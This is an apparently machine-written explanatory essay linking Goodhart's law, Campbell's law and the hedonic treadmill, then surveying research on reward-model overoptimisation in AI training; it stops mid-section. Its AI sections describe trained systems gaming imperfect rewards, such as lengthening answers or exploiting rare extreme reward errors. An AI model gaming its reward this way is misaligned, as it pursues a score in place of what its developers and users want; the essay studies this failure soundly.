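# Goodhart's Law and the Hedonic Treadmill: When Measured Gains Stop Bringing Real Improvement

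## What Goodhart's law and the hedonic treadmill say

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people start using it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the first version in 1975 while discussing monetary policy. The hedonic treadmill is a conjecture from psychology, dating from 1971, that people get used to improvements in their lives and end up about as happy as they were before. In both cases, one thing rises, but what people hoped would rise with it does not.

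### Rats and a pay rise

In 1902 the French colonial administration in Hanoi set out to kill the city's rats to fight bubonic plague. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* puts the number killed on 21 June alone at 20,112. The administration also paid residents a bounty of one cent for each rat tail they brought to the municipal office, which spared officials from disposing of the carcasses. Residents brought in many tails, but then living rats without tails began to appear in the city, and officials found people on the outskirts breeding rats for the bounty. The historian Michael G. Vann, who wrote a graphic history of the affair, calls it a story of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful" in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. The surviving records are incomplete, so it is hard to say what share of the tails came from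 farmed rats.

The administration wanted fewer rats and, through that, less plague. This was its goal, meaning what people actually want, which is often impossible to observe directly. Officials couldn't count the rats in the sewers, so they counted tails. The tail count was the proxy, the measure that stands in for the goal and that people work to raise instead. Before the bounty, a tail was decent evidence of a dead rat because nobody had a reason to own one without the other. The bounty of one cent a tail gave people a reason. Optimisation pressure is how strongly people or machines select options or adjust their behaviour to raise the proxy. A bounty of ten cents would have increased it.

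Suppose an employee's monthly pay rises from 3,000 to 3,300 euros. The first few payslips bring pleasure, but a year later the employee is used to 3,300, and a month at 3,000 would feel like a loss. This is hedonic adaptation, psychologists' term for the fading of the emotional effect of a lasting change. The reference point, the level against which a person feels an outcome as a gain or a loss, has moved from 3,000 to 3,300. If lasting happiness is the goal and income the proxy, the proxy has risen by a tenth but happiness is back where it was. The raise is still real, though, because nobody has faked the figure and the extra 300 euros still pay for things.

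### Three wordings of the law

In the 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to hold down inflation by controlling the growth of the money supply. They relied on past data in which certain measures of the money supply had risen and fallen with spending. The goal was steady prices, and the proxy was whichever measure the bank chose to target. Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, remarked at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

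Goodhart meant the line as a humorous aside, by his own later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), but the observation behind it was serious. The old relationships could be expected to weaken somewhat after 1973–74, with an oil shock, a sharp rise in inflation and a property boom and bust. Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that policymakers had chosen as targets. Because the other measures went through the same upheaval, this comparison is better evidence than an account of failure alone, though it is still one observer's reading of one turbulent period.

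Banks can invent new kinds of deposit or loan, and customers can shift their money into them. If the authorities restrict one category, business moves to another that the target does not cover, and the targeted figure grows more slowly while spending continues. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns regularities that are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in place while the data were accumulating. A policy that relies on such a regularity gives people a reason to change those institutions.

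The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appears in her 1997 paper on auditing in British universities and draws on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was the 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. Her wording covers any measure in any institution, while Goodhart had statistical relationships in mind. It is also more categorical, because Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse, so some may survive.

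The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell had been working on the same problem in social policy, where governments wanted numbers to show whether their programmes worked. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed two "pessimistic laws". The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers combine the two as Campbell's law.

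Campbell's clearest case is a schooling experiment in Texarkana. Outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. They turned out to be teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. They argued that they had met the agreed goal of raising scores on that test, which amounted to denying any gap between proxy and goal. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence. But once the scores become the aim of the teaching, they lose that value, and the teaching gets worse as well.

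That last clause separates Campbell's version from the other two. Goodhart's version can hold without making anyone worse off, as when a central bank loses a useful indicator and has to find another. If people in Hanoi had only brought in tails from rats that were going to die anyway, officials would have had a misleading count and the same number of rats. Breeding rats for the bounty added to the problem the bounty was meant to solve, and only Campbell's wording covers that. He found a similar effect in police work. Some American departments judged themselves by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This raised the clearance rate and gave the lightest sentences to the criminals who confessed to the most crimes.

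Campbell also illustrated the role of pressure by comparing Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Voting there had elaborate precautions against fraud and the census had hardly any, yet people in the region trusted the census figures and distrusted the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right. People had constantly tried to tamper with votes because votes decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census figures for political decisions until recently.

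Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal" and at first claimed the laws only for the United States, though he also cited Soviet factories that made only the largest nails when their targets were set by weight and only the smallest when they were set by number. He noticed exceptions too. The census and the cost-of-living index seemed to him relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why. The popular one-line version, in which every target ruins its measure, is therefore stronger than Campbell's claim. How far a proxy diverges from a goal under pressure depends on how the two are connected, and this dependence has been studied mathematically.

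### The treadmill, and Campbell again

Five years before that paper, Campbell and a fellow psychologist, Philip Brickman, introduced and named the hedonic treadmill in an essay for a symposium on adaptation-level theory. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) recounts how Helson developed this theory from work on colour vision. Someone who puts on tinted glasses sees a tinted world at first and, after a while, a nearly normal one, because the visual system comes to treat the tint as neutral. Helson claimed more generally that people judge any stimulus against a level set by their earlier and surrounding experience.

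Brickman and Campbell (1971), in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, extended this idea from colour to happiness. *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution* (Campbell, 1975) set out the steps. A person's own past and the rewards they see others receive determine a neutral level. People experience anything above that level as pleasure or success, and anything below it as pain or failure. If rewards stay above the neutral level, it rises until what used to please is "neutral or worse". People living in a paradise created by planners would therefore feel the usual mixture of pleasure, boredom and pain. By the same theory, people would suffer at first after a lasting fall in living standards, then recover their normal balance.

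The neutral level depends both on what people are used to and on what others around them have. The employee with 3,300 euros may stop enjoying the rise over time as she gets used to it. She may also never enjoy it, if she learns on the first day that her colleagues are getting 3,600. *Treadmill* usually refers to getting used to things, but the 1971 essay covered both influences, and the review chapter *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well Being* notes that the essay put much weight on comparison with others.

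The same chapter quotes the essay as calling pleasure "by its very nature transient" and, as a goal, "an ever-receding illusion". Brickman and Campbell thought an individual could escape the treadmill only by giving up evaluative judgements altogether. Campbell compared this to the advice of Buddha and Saint Francis, and pointed out that both had started life with every comfort. The essay made these strong claims without new data on people's happiness. It extended a theory of perception to human welfare, and researchers tested the idea later.

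Campbell contributed to both ideas, and he came close to combining them in a paper he wrote in 1971 but did not publish until twenty years later. *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (Campbell, 1991) sketched a society that would test its reforms as experiments and judge them partly by their effect on the quality of life. In the section on measurement, he warned that indicators were likely to change in validity once decisions depended on them. About two pages later, he cited his essay with Brickman for the point that reports of well-being depend on what people compare themselves with. He also proposed an experiment in which interviewers would begin by reminding people either of their own past or of how others live now, then see what difference this made to the well-being they reported.

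Both effects could therefore distort the same survey. Suppose a city asks residents every year how satisfied they are and uses the answers to allocate money. Residents who know this have a reason to complain more, and Campbell feared that such surveys might show things getting worse while they were getting better. Residents who have grown used to better services may sincerely report no more satisfaction than before. Campbell treated these as separate difficulties for the survey designer. The 1975 paper explains the treadmill at length but does not discuss corrupted indicators. The 1976 paper covers corrupted indicators at length without discussing the treadmill, and it does not cite his essay with Brickman. None of the three papers describes the two effects as one process, though they are a small part of a long career and he may have made the connection elsewhere.

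### How a reward trains an AI system

Developers of artificial intelligence face the problem of proxies in an unusually literal form, because they often train their systems on a score, called the reward. The system produces an output, such as an answer to a question, and a program scores it. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the system's internal settings to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle, called reinforcement learning, repeats many times.

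For some tasks the reward is easy to compute. A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and code passes a set of tests or fails them. Even then, the reward may not match the goal, since code can pass the tests without doing what the programmer needed.

No simple program can determine whether an answer is helpful or honest, so developers ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question. Asking a person about every answer during training would take far too long. Developers instead use a set of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, which becomes the reward for the system the developers are trying to build. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

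The goal here is an answer that is good for the person who asked. The raters' choices are already a proxy for that, because raters may be in a hurry, know little about the subject or enjoy flattery. The reward model's score is in turn a proxy for the raters' choices, extrapolated from a limited number of them. Training then automatically optimises for this score. If raters slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model will tend to learn this preference, and further training can lengthen the answers whether or not the extra length helps anybody. The rat breeders of Hanoi understood the bounty they were exploiting, but this can happen without any intention to cheat, because a training algorithm just strengthens whatever scored highly.

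Either idea could describe a reward that climbs while the answers get no better, but it is unclear whether the two ideas describe the same failure or two that look alike. If income is the proxy and lasting happiness is the goal, the treadmill looks very much like Goodhart's law at work inside one person, who puts more and more effort into raising a number that no longer makes them happier. But a government might want better living conditions and use reported happiness as its proxy. If conditions improve and people get used to them, the goal has risen while the proxy has stayed flat, the opposite of what happened in Hanoi. The causes may differ too. The link between tails and dead rats broke only because of a bounty, whereas the pleasure of a pay rise could fade even if the employee had never chased it.

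## How optimising a measure separates it from its goal

When people in Hanoi bred rats, rat tails stopped being a reliable measure of dead rats. A proxy can also stop tracking its goal when nobody cheats, and even when nobody knows that a measure is in use. Whether the goal then gets worse, stops improving or improves more slowly depends on a few assumptions about how the proxy and the goal are connected.

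### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional effect comes from ordinary error. Suppose a school wants its most able pupils for a mathematics team. It uses marks on one test as a proxy for ability and picks the pupils with the highest marks. A mark reflects both ability and luck on the day, so these pupils are more able and luckier than average, and they would tend to do somewhat worse on a second test. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, because anyone who selects for an inexact measure also selects for its errors.

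The extremal effect appears when selection reaches conditions that nobody had observed when they chose the proxy. Near the ground, wind gets faster with height, so a company that wants strong wind can use height as its proxy. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the relationship changes, and a rule learned from towers no longer applies. Sometimes the relationship is the same everywhere but the rule was always too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a nearly straight part of a curve.

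The causal effect occurs only when somebody intervenes. For example, a company surveys a windy plain, using wind speed as a proxy for how much electricity a windmill there would generate, and then builds hundreds of windmills. The windmills slow the wind, so the survey no longer predicts their output, even if its readings were accurate when the company took them.

The adversarial effect involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example that closely resembles the Hanoi bounty. In a story that may be a legend, a colonial reward for dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant also place Campbell's law in this category.

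The mechanisms often occur together, and knowing which one is at work helps in finding a remedy. Predicting how much damage to expect also requires knowing how large the errors in the proxy can get.

### A selection worked in numbers

Suppose a proxy M is the sum of the goal G and an error X, so that M = G + X. G and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Somebody looks through many options and finds one with M = 3. How high should they expect its G to be?

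G and X have the same distribution, and only their sum, M, is known, so each is expected to contribute half of it. When M is 3, the expected value of G is 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. When M is 6, the expected value of G is 3. Expected G therefore rises by half a point for every point of M, however strong the selection is. In general, G's expected share of M is the variance of G divided by the variance of M. If G had a variance of 1 and X a variance of 3, that share would be a quarter.

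About one option in 59 scores 3 or more, and about one in 90,000 scores 6 or more. Somebody who could see G directly and applied the same one-in-59 standard would set the threshold at a G of about 2.1 rather than 1.5. Selecting by the proxy therefore gives a lower G than selecting by G itself, and anyone who expects a score of 3 to mean a G of 3 will be disappointed, but a higher score still tends to mean a higher G.

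Now suppose the error has a heavy tail, meaning that its probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows. In this example, doubling the error makes it only sixteen times less likely, whereas with the normal error above, going from 3 to 6 makes it about 730,000 times less likely. G still has a normal distribution. An option can reach a given score with equal contributions from G and error, or through error alone, with G at its average of 0. The table compares these two routes.

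| Score | With a normal error | With a heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Even split 9 times likelier | Even split 5 times likelier |
| 6 | Even split 8,100 times likelier | Error alone 6 times likelier |
| 12 | Even split over a quadrillion times likelier | Error alone 4 million times likelier |

A score of 6 can come from an even split, with G and the error both at 3, or from an error of 6 with G at 0. A G of 3 is 90 times less likely than a G of 0, while an error of 3 is only 16 times more likely than an error of 6, so the even split is less likely overall. The imbalance grows with the score because the normal curve falls ever more steeply and the heavy tail does not. As the score rises, the expected goal therefore first climbs, then sinks back towards 0, so that an option with an enormous score is about as good as one drawn at random.

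### Weak and strong effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out whether the score still correlates with the goal among the highest-scoring options, say the top 1 per cent. They did this for several combinations of goal and error. The Goodhart effect is weak if the correlation vanishes, so that optimising the score further does nothing for the goal, and strong if the correlation turns negative, so that optimising further does harm.

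Their simplest weak case has a goal that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and an exponential error. Suppose the error averages 0.1. When an exponential error exceeds a threshold, it does so by 0.1 on average, whether the threshold is 5 or 50. Once the required score is above 1, raising it further therefore eliminates good and bad options in equal proportion. The expected goal stays at about 0.9 while the score climbs without limit. Selection up to that point is still useful, since an option picked at random would average only 0.5.

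With normal errors, the correlation between the measure and the goal within the top group also shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak effect. The correlation shrinks because nearly all the options above a very high bar score just above it, so their scores differ too little to rank them. Even calling the effect very weak can mislead, because in the worked example the goal keeps rising as the bar rises.

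The strong effect appears when the goal is again between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution like the one in the table. An error that exceeds a high threshold then does so by an amount proportional to the threshold. An option with a low G needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so when it passes, it tends to overshoot by more. The very highest scores therefore belong disproportionately to the worse options. In one of their calculations, the proxy and the goal started out almost perfectly correlated. As selection became stricter, the expected goal rose from 0.5 to nearly 1, then fell sharply back to 0.5.

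This is harmful only in comparison with stopping at the right moment. The goal falls back to the level of an unselected option and no lower, so the result is no worse than if the proxy had never been used. Much of the alarm about strong Goodhart effects depends on which comparison a writer is making.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how strictly one can safely select under such errors. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 between the proxy and the goal is enough to select the top 14 per cent but no smaller share, and selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, they estimate that a correlation of 0.99 is enough to select one option in about 50 billion. A high correlation across all the options is therefore a poor guide to the top of the range unless one also knows the shape of the errors' tail.

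The tail of the goal's distribution also matters. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options approaches 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. This could happen when a few options are far better than the rest and measurement errors are modest by comparison. If the error has the thicker tail, the correlation turns negative, but in one such calculation this happened only when selection reached about one option in four million, much later than the rough rule suggests.

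### Errors that depend on the goal

The argument so far assumes that the error is independent of how good an option is, which is often unrealistic. A dishonest report may look more impressive than an honest one because its writer has left out the failures. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption and studied two cases.

In their first case the goal and the error follow normal curves jointly, with any degree of correlation between them. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the expected goal above a high threshold m is approximately

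(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the half-rate of the worked example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction above zero, so dependence between the two changes how fast the goal rises but not whether it rises. The fraction is negative only if a + c, the covariance between the proxy and the goal, is negative. In that case the proxy already tended to fall as the goal rose, before anybody optimised it.

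They call this outcome benign because the correlation at the top disappears while the goal keeps improving. They also redefine the other labels, calling an effect strong only if the goal falls to its lowest possible value. The power-law case in which the goal returns to its average therefore counts as weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called it strong. Here, *strong* still means that further optimisation does harm.

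The second case is strong on either definition. The goal is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and worse options tend to have larger errors. Errors over the whole population have a heavy tail. Selecting for a high score therefore selects for a large error, and so for a bad option. If doubling the size of an error makes errors that large four times rarer, the options that score above 100 have an expected goal of about one ten-thousandth. With a lighter tail, where doubling makes them eight times rarer, the expected goal is about one millionth. A lighter tail was safer when errors were independent, but here it is more harmful because a huge error is even stronger evidence of a bad option.

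El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed an extreme example with a worse result. The error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, so ordinary accuracy checks would reveal no problem. But the error's tail is slightly thicker for worse options, and options can be arbitrarily bad, so the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a less artificial situation, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have been shown. The goal was the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. The proxy was the same satisfaction, calculated on the wrong assumption that past content influences the user much less than it does. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored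 only 986 on the goal, while another candidate scored 56,539 on the goal. They present this result as suggestive, not as evidence about real recommender systems, but it shows how one wrong assumption can produce very large errors when an algorithm changes its users' tastes.

### Training with a penalty for drifting

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The hope is that the reward model will be accurate for answers like those it learned from, and that the penalty will keep the answers in that range. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If P(x) is the probability that the trained model produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the starting model does, then

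KL = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

summed over all outputs. Training aims for the highest value of the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this protects the goal again depends on the tail of the error. Suppose the error has a heavy tail, so that the starting model produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs and an error above a million once in 10^18. Training could raise the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1 per cent, which would add at least 10 points to the average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 would also add at least 10 points, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. By favouring ever larger and rarer errors, training can increase the average reward by any amount with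 almost no penalty.

Nearly all of the model's outputs would be the same as before, so performance on the goal would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the goal itself has a light tail, a model that has barely drifted from the starting model can be almost no better than it, however high its reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, which overstates the result, because the model need not be worse than it was at the start.

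The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that drift and reward would more likely both keep growing under a fixed penalty, in which case performance on the goal might improve too. They worry more about training that caps drift at a fixed limit. A model that already earns a large reward from rare, extreme errors can then increase it most efficiently by making those errors more extreme and letting its other answers get worse. Putting an upper bound on the reward would rule out this problem, but it would introduce a new error where the real stakes are unbounded, as in share trading.

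The penalty works as hoped when the error has a light tail and is independent of the goal. If the goal also has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the goal's expected value without limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have gained 0.026 points of reward with a KL divergence of more than 13, far less reward for its divergence than in the heavy-tailed example. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and the models are small by current standards.

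This result implies that the goal should not fall if errors are light-tailed and independent, but other researchers had already measured it falling when they trained language models hard against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because whatever produces an undeservedly high reward may also make the answer worse. They give an example of how little dependence is needed to limit the goal. The goal is normally distributed, and the score is exact for very good and very bad options. For ordinary options, whose goal lies between −1 and 1, the score has a normal error with a variance of 4. Neither the goal nor the error has a heavy tail, and the error averages zero for every kind of option. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary options with lucky errors, so the expected goal cannot keep rising past 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result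 for light tails therefore holds for goals and errors that are jointly normal, but does not extend to light tails in general.

### What the proxy leaves out

Optimising a proxy can do harm even when the proxy has no random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several features of the world and a machine whose proxy includes only some of them. All the features draw on the same limited resources, and the machine keeps improving the proxy in any feasible way.

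Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers value four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is the sum of these two.

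Suppose that no feature can fall below 0, and that the site begins with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being. The goal is then 18 and the proxy is 6. Shifting attention towards the measured features at first raises the goal as well as the proxy, because the site had neglected those features. When all four features reach 5, the proxy is 10 and the goal is 20, its highest possible value. The machine can raise the proxy further by taking attention from diversity and well-being until both are at 0 and the measured features are at about 7.1 each. The proxy then reaches its maximum of 14.1, but the goal has also fallen to 14.1, well below its starting value of 18.

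Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation process settles, every feature omitted from the measure ends at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on a measured feature and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

Whether this amounts to harm depends on how much the omitted features matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for any level of value, the set of states of the world that reach that level and that available resources allow must be compact. This roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads out of the set, either because resources don't allow the state or because its value is too low. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns make the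 first condition plausible, since each further gain in revenue is worth less while each further loss of well-being hurts more.

Neth's 2026 philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that compactness is the wrong condition and, in one respect, too weak. Suppose the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. The goal is their sum, and the proxy is happiness alone. Neither can be negative, and feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The compactness condition holds, but maximising the proxy doesn't always reduce the goal. It leads to a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, so the goal falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. The theorem guarantees a loss only if beauty can fall low enough, and here it can't fall below zero.

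In another respect, compactness is too strong, because it rules out every measure of value with a lower bound. Many reasonable measures have one, and optimising a proxy can still lead to a worse outcome under them.

Neth's preferred replacement is a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and any feasible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Given the earlier theorem that omitted features end at their minimum, maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. This conclusion follows nearly immediately, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether Actual Balance is true of a particular case. It seems true of a university department that publishes ever more papers with no significance at all, but less likely for a country so poor that growth in income would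 outweigh the loss of almost anything else.

Both versions of the model describe where the process ends but not how soon, and in both, nothing outside the process restores the drained features. If the machine can hold every omitted feature constant, all gains on the proxy are real gains, but this requires somebody to monitor the features that were too hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that revising the proxy often enough can prevent the loss.

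### Running into a wall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a geometric account of why the goal often rises before it falls. They described each way a system could behave by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. This list of frequencies is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the achievable points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and behaviour earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the goal are two directions with some angle between them.

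A walker wants to get as far east as possible (the goal) but follows a compass that points north-east (the proxy). At first, every metre walked takes the walker about 0.7 metres further east. Then a wall blocks the way, running from south-south-east to north-north-west. The walker follows it north-north-west, because that still gains ground to the north-east, but now loses about 0.4 metres to the west with every metre. The compass was equally inaccurate throughout, but following it became harmful once the wall left only routes on which gaining ground to the north-east meant losing ground to the east.

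This explains why a reversal is less likely when the angle between proxy and goal is small, and why reversals tend to come late. As training continues, it reaches more faces of the solid, and each step in the remaining directions raises the proxy by less. Heavy tails are not involved, because the solid is finite.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the effect is in small artificial tasks: grids in which an agent has to reach a corner, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and random networks with up to 512 states. For each task they drew a true reward and a series of proxies at increasing distances from it, then optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their 30,400 cases. This share depends on how they drew the rewards and is not a direct estimate for language models. But it shows that a reversal can happen in quite ordinary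 tasks, and that most imperfect proxies in this collection did not produce one.

The geometry also suggests when to stop training. Suppose a developer can't observe the true reward but is confident that its direction is within some angle θ of the proxy's. Training should stop when the gain in the proxy, divided by the change in behaviour that produced it, drops below sin θ times the strength of the proxy reward. Beyond this point, further training would lower at least one of the rewards that the developer considers possible. This rule prevented the reversal every time in the experiments.

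The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even though most of the others would still rise. On average, this lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the kind of task and its size. The rule also depends on a correct value for the angle θ. If a developer overestimates it, the rule stops too early, and if they underestimate it, the rule may give no protection.

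### Limited capability

Stopping early can keep a system from getting too good at pursuing its proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) generalises this idea. It studies objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. The goal is what the designer values, the proxy is the objective the designer manages to specify, and a fully capable agent finds the best way to achieve the proxy in its actual environment.

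They compared a robot controlled by a random, untrained network with a supremely capable robot that pursues a randomly chosen objective. The first will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while the second could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels, so in this model a catastrophe requires a competent robot.

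Their first theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the designer's values that a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the designer must then identify many safe outcomes in case some can't be reached.

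The size of the result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If values run up to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the corresponding figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.001, the first factor is only about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot of human judgement but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for their own example, a coding agent, by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of them. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. They relax this assumption by letting outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but argue that the requirement could remain just as large.

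Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more hopeful. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy, optimised to some degree, does better than the best uninformed behaviour. This requires only that behaviours which look equally good in advance sometimes differ in how good they really are. Optimising the proxy slightly can then favour the better behaviours without enabling the agent to find bizarre outcomes. An imperfect proxy can therefore be safe and useful when a limited agent optimises it, but catastrophic when an unlimited agent does.

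Goldilocks' law establishes that a suitable level of optimisation pressure exists, but it doesn't include a method for finding that level, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting an agent's capability limits the good it can do.

### Harm, wasted effort or neither

The table sets out what each set of assumptions implies for the goal as optimisation of the proxy continues.

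| Relationship between proxy and goal | Effect of further optimisation | Where the goal ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal errors | Neither harm nor waste: it helps at a reduced rate | Ever higher |
| Independent power-law errors, with a thinner tail than the goal's | Neither: the proxy becomes more reliable | Ever higher |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential errors | Wasted effort after a certain point | Level, and close to its maximum if errors are small |
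| Independent errors with a much heavier tail than the goal's | Harm after a peak | Back at the average of unselected options |
| Larger or heavier-tailed errors for worse options | Harm | At its minimum, or falling without limit |
| Omitted features that compete for resources | Eventual harm if the omitted features matter enough | Possibly above or below its starting value |

Researchers disagree about which row describes a powerful AI system. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should expect the strong effect by default. A written objective never captures everything its designers want, and a trained system never satisfies even the written objective exactly, so gaps always remain between the goal and what the system pursues. Nobody has a mathematical description of these gaps, so Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish them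 from the kind that causes a collapse under optimisation pressure, or predict where the collapse would begin. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems.

The argument justifies caution, but it does not show that harm is likely. The theorems establish what follows from each kind of gap, not how probable each one is. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not have obviously heavy tails, and most of the proxies in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments never produced a reversal. However, light tails offer little reassurance if errors depend on the goal, which can easily happen when a system influences its users or its own tests. The stopping rule identifies a safe point in advance only if the developer can set a reliable upper limit on the proxy's error, and Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can.

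## What happens when AI systems are trained hard on an imperfect reward

Researchers can measure how far a proxy drifts from its goal in an experiment where they know the goal exactly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, ran one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they defined the goal as the score given by one large reward model, which they called the gold reward model. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. The smaller models' scores were the proxies.

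### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. A larger n applies more optimisation pressure without changing the model. The second method, reinforcement learning, trains the model to produce answers with higher proxy scores. For both methods, they used KL divergence to measure how far the distribution of answers had moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

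With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The stage at which the proxy still rises and the goal falls is called overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these two curves fitted the gain in the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score improves and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, where the gain is 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8 standard deviations of the gold score.

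| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

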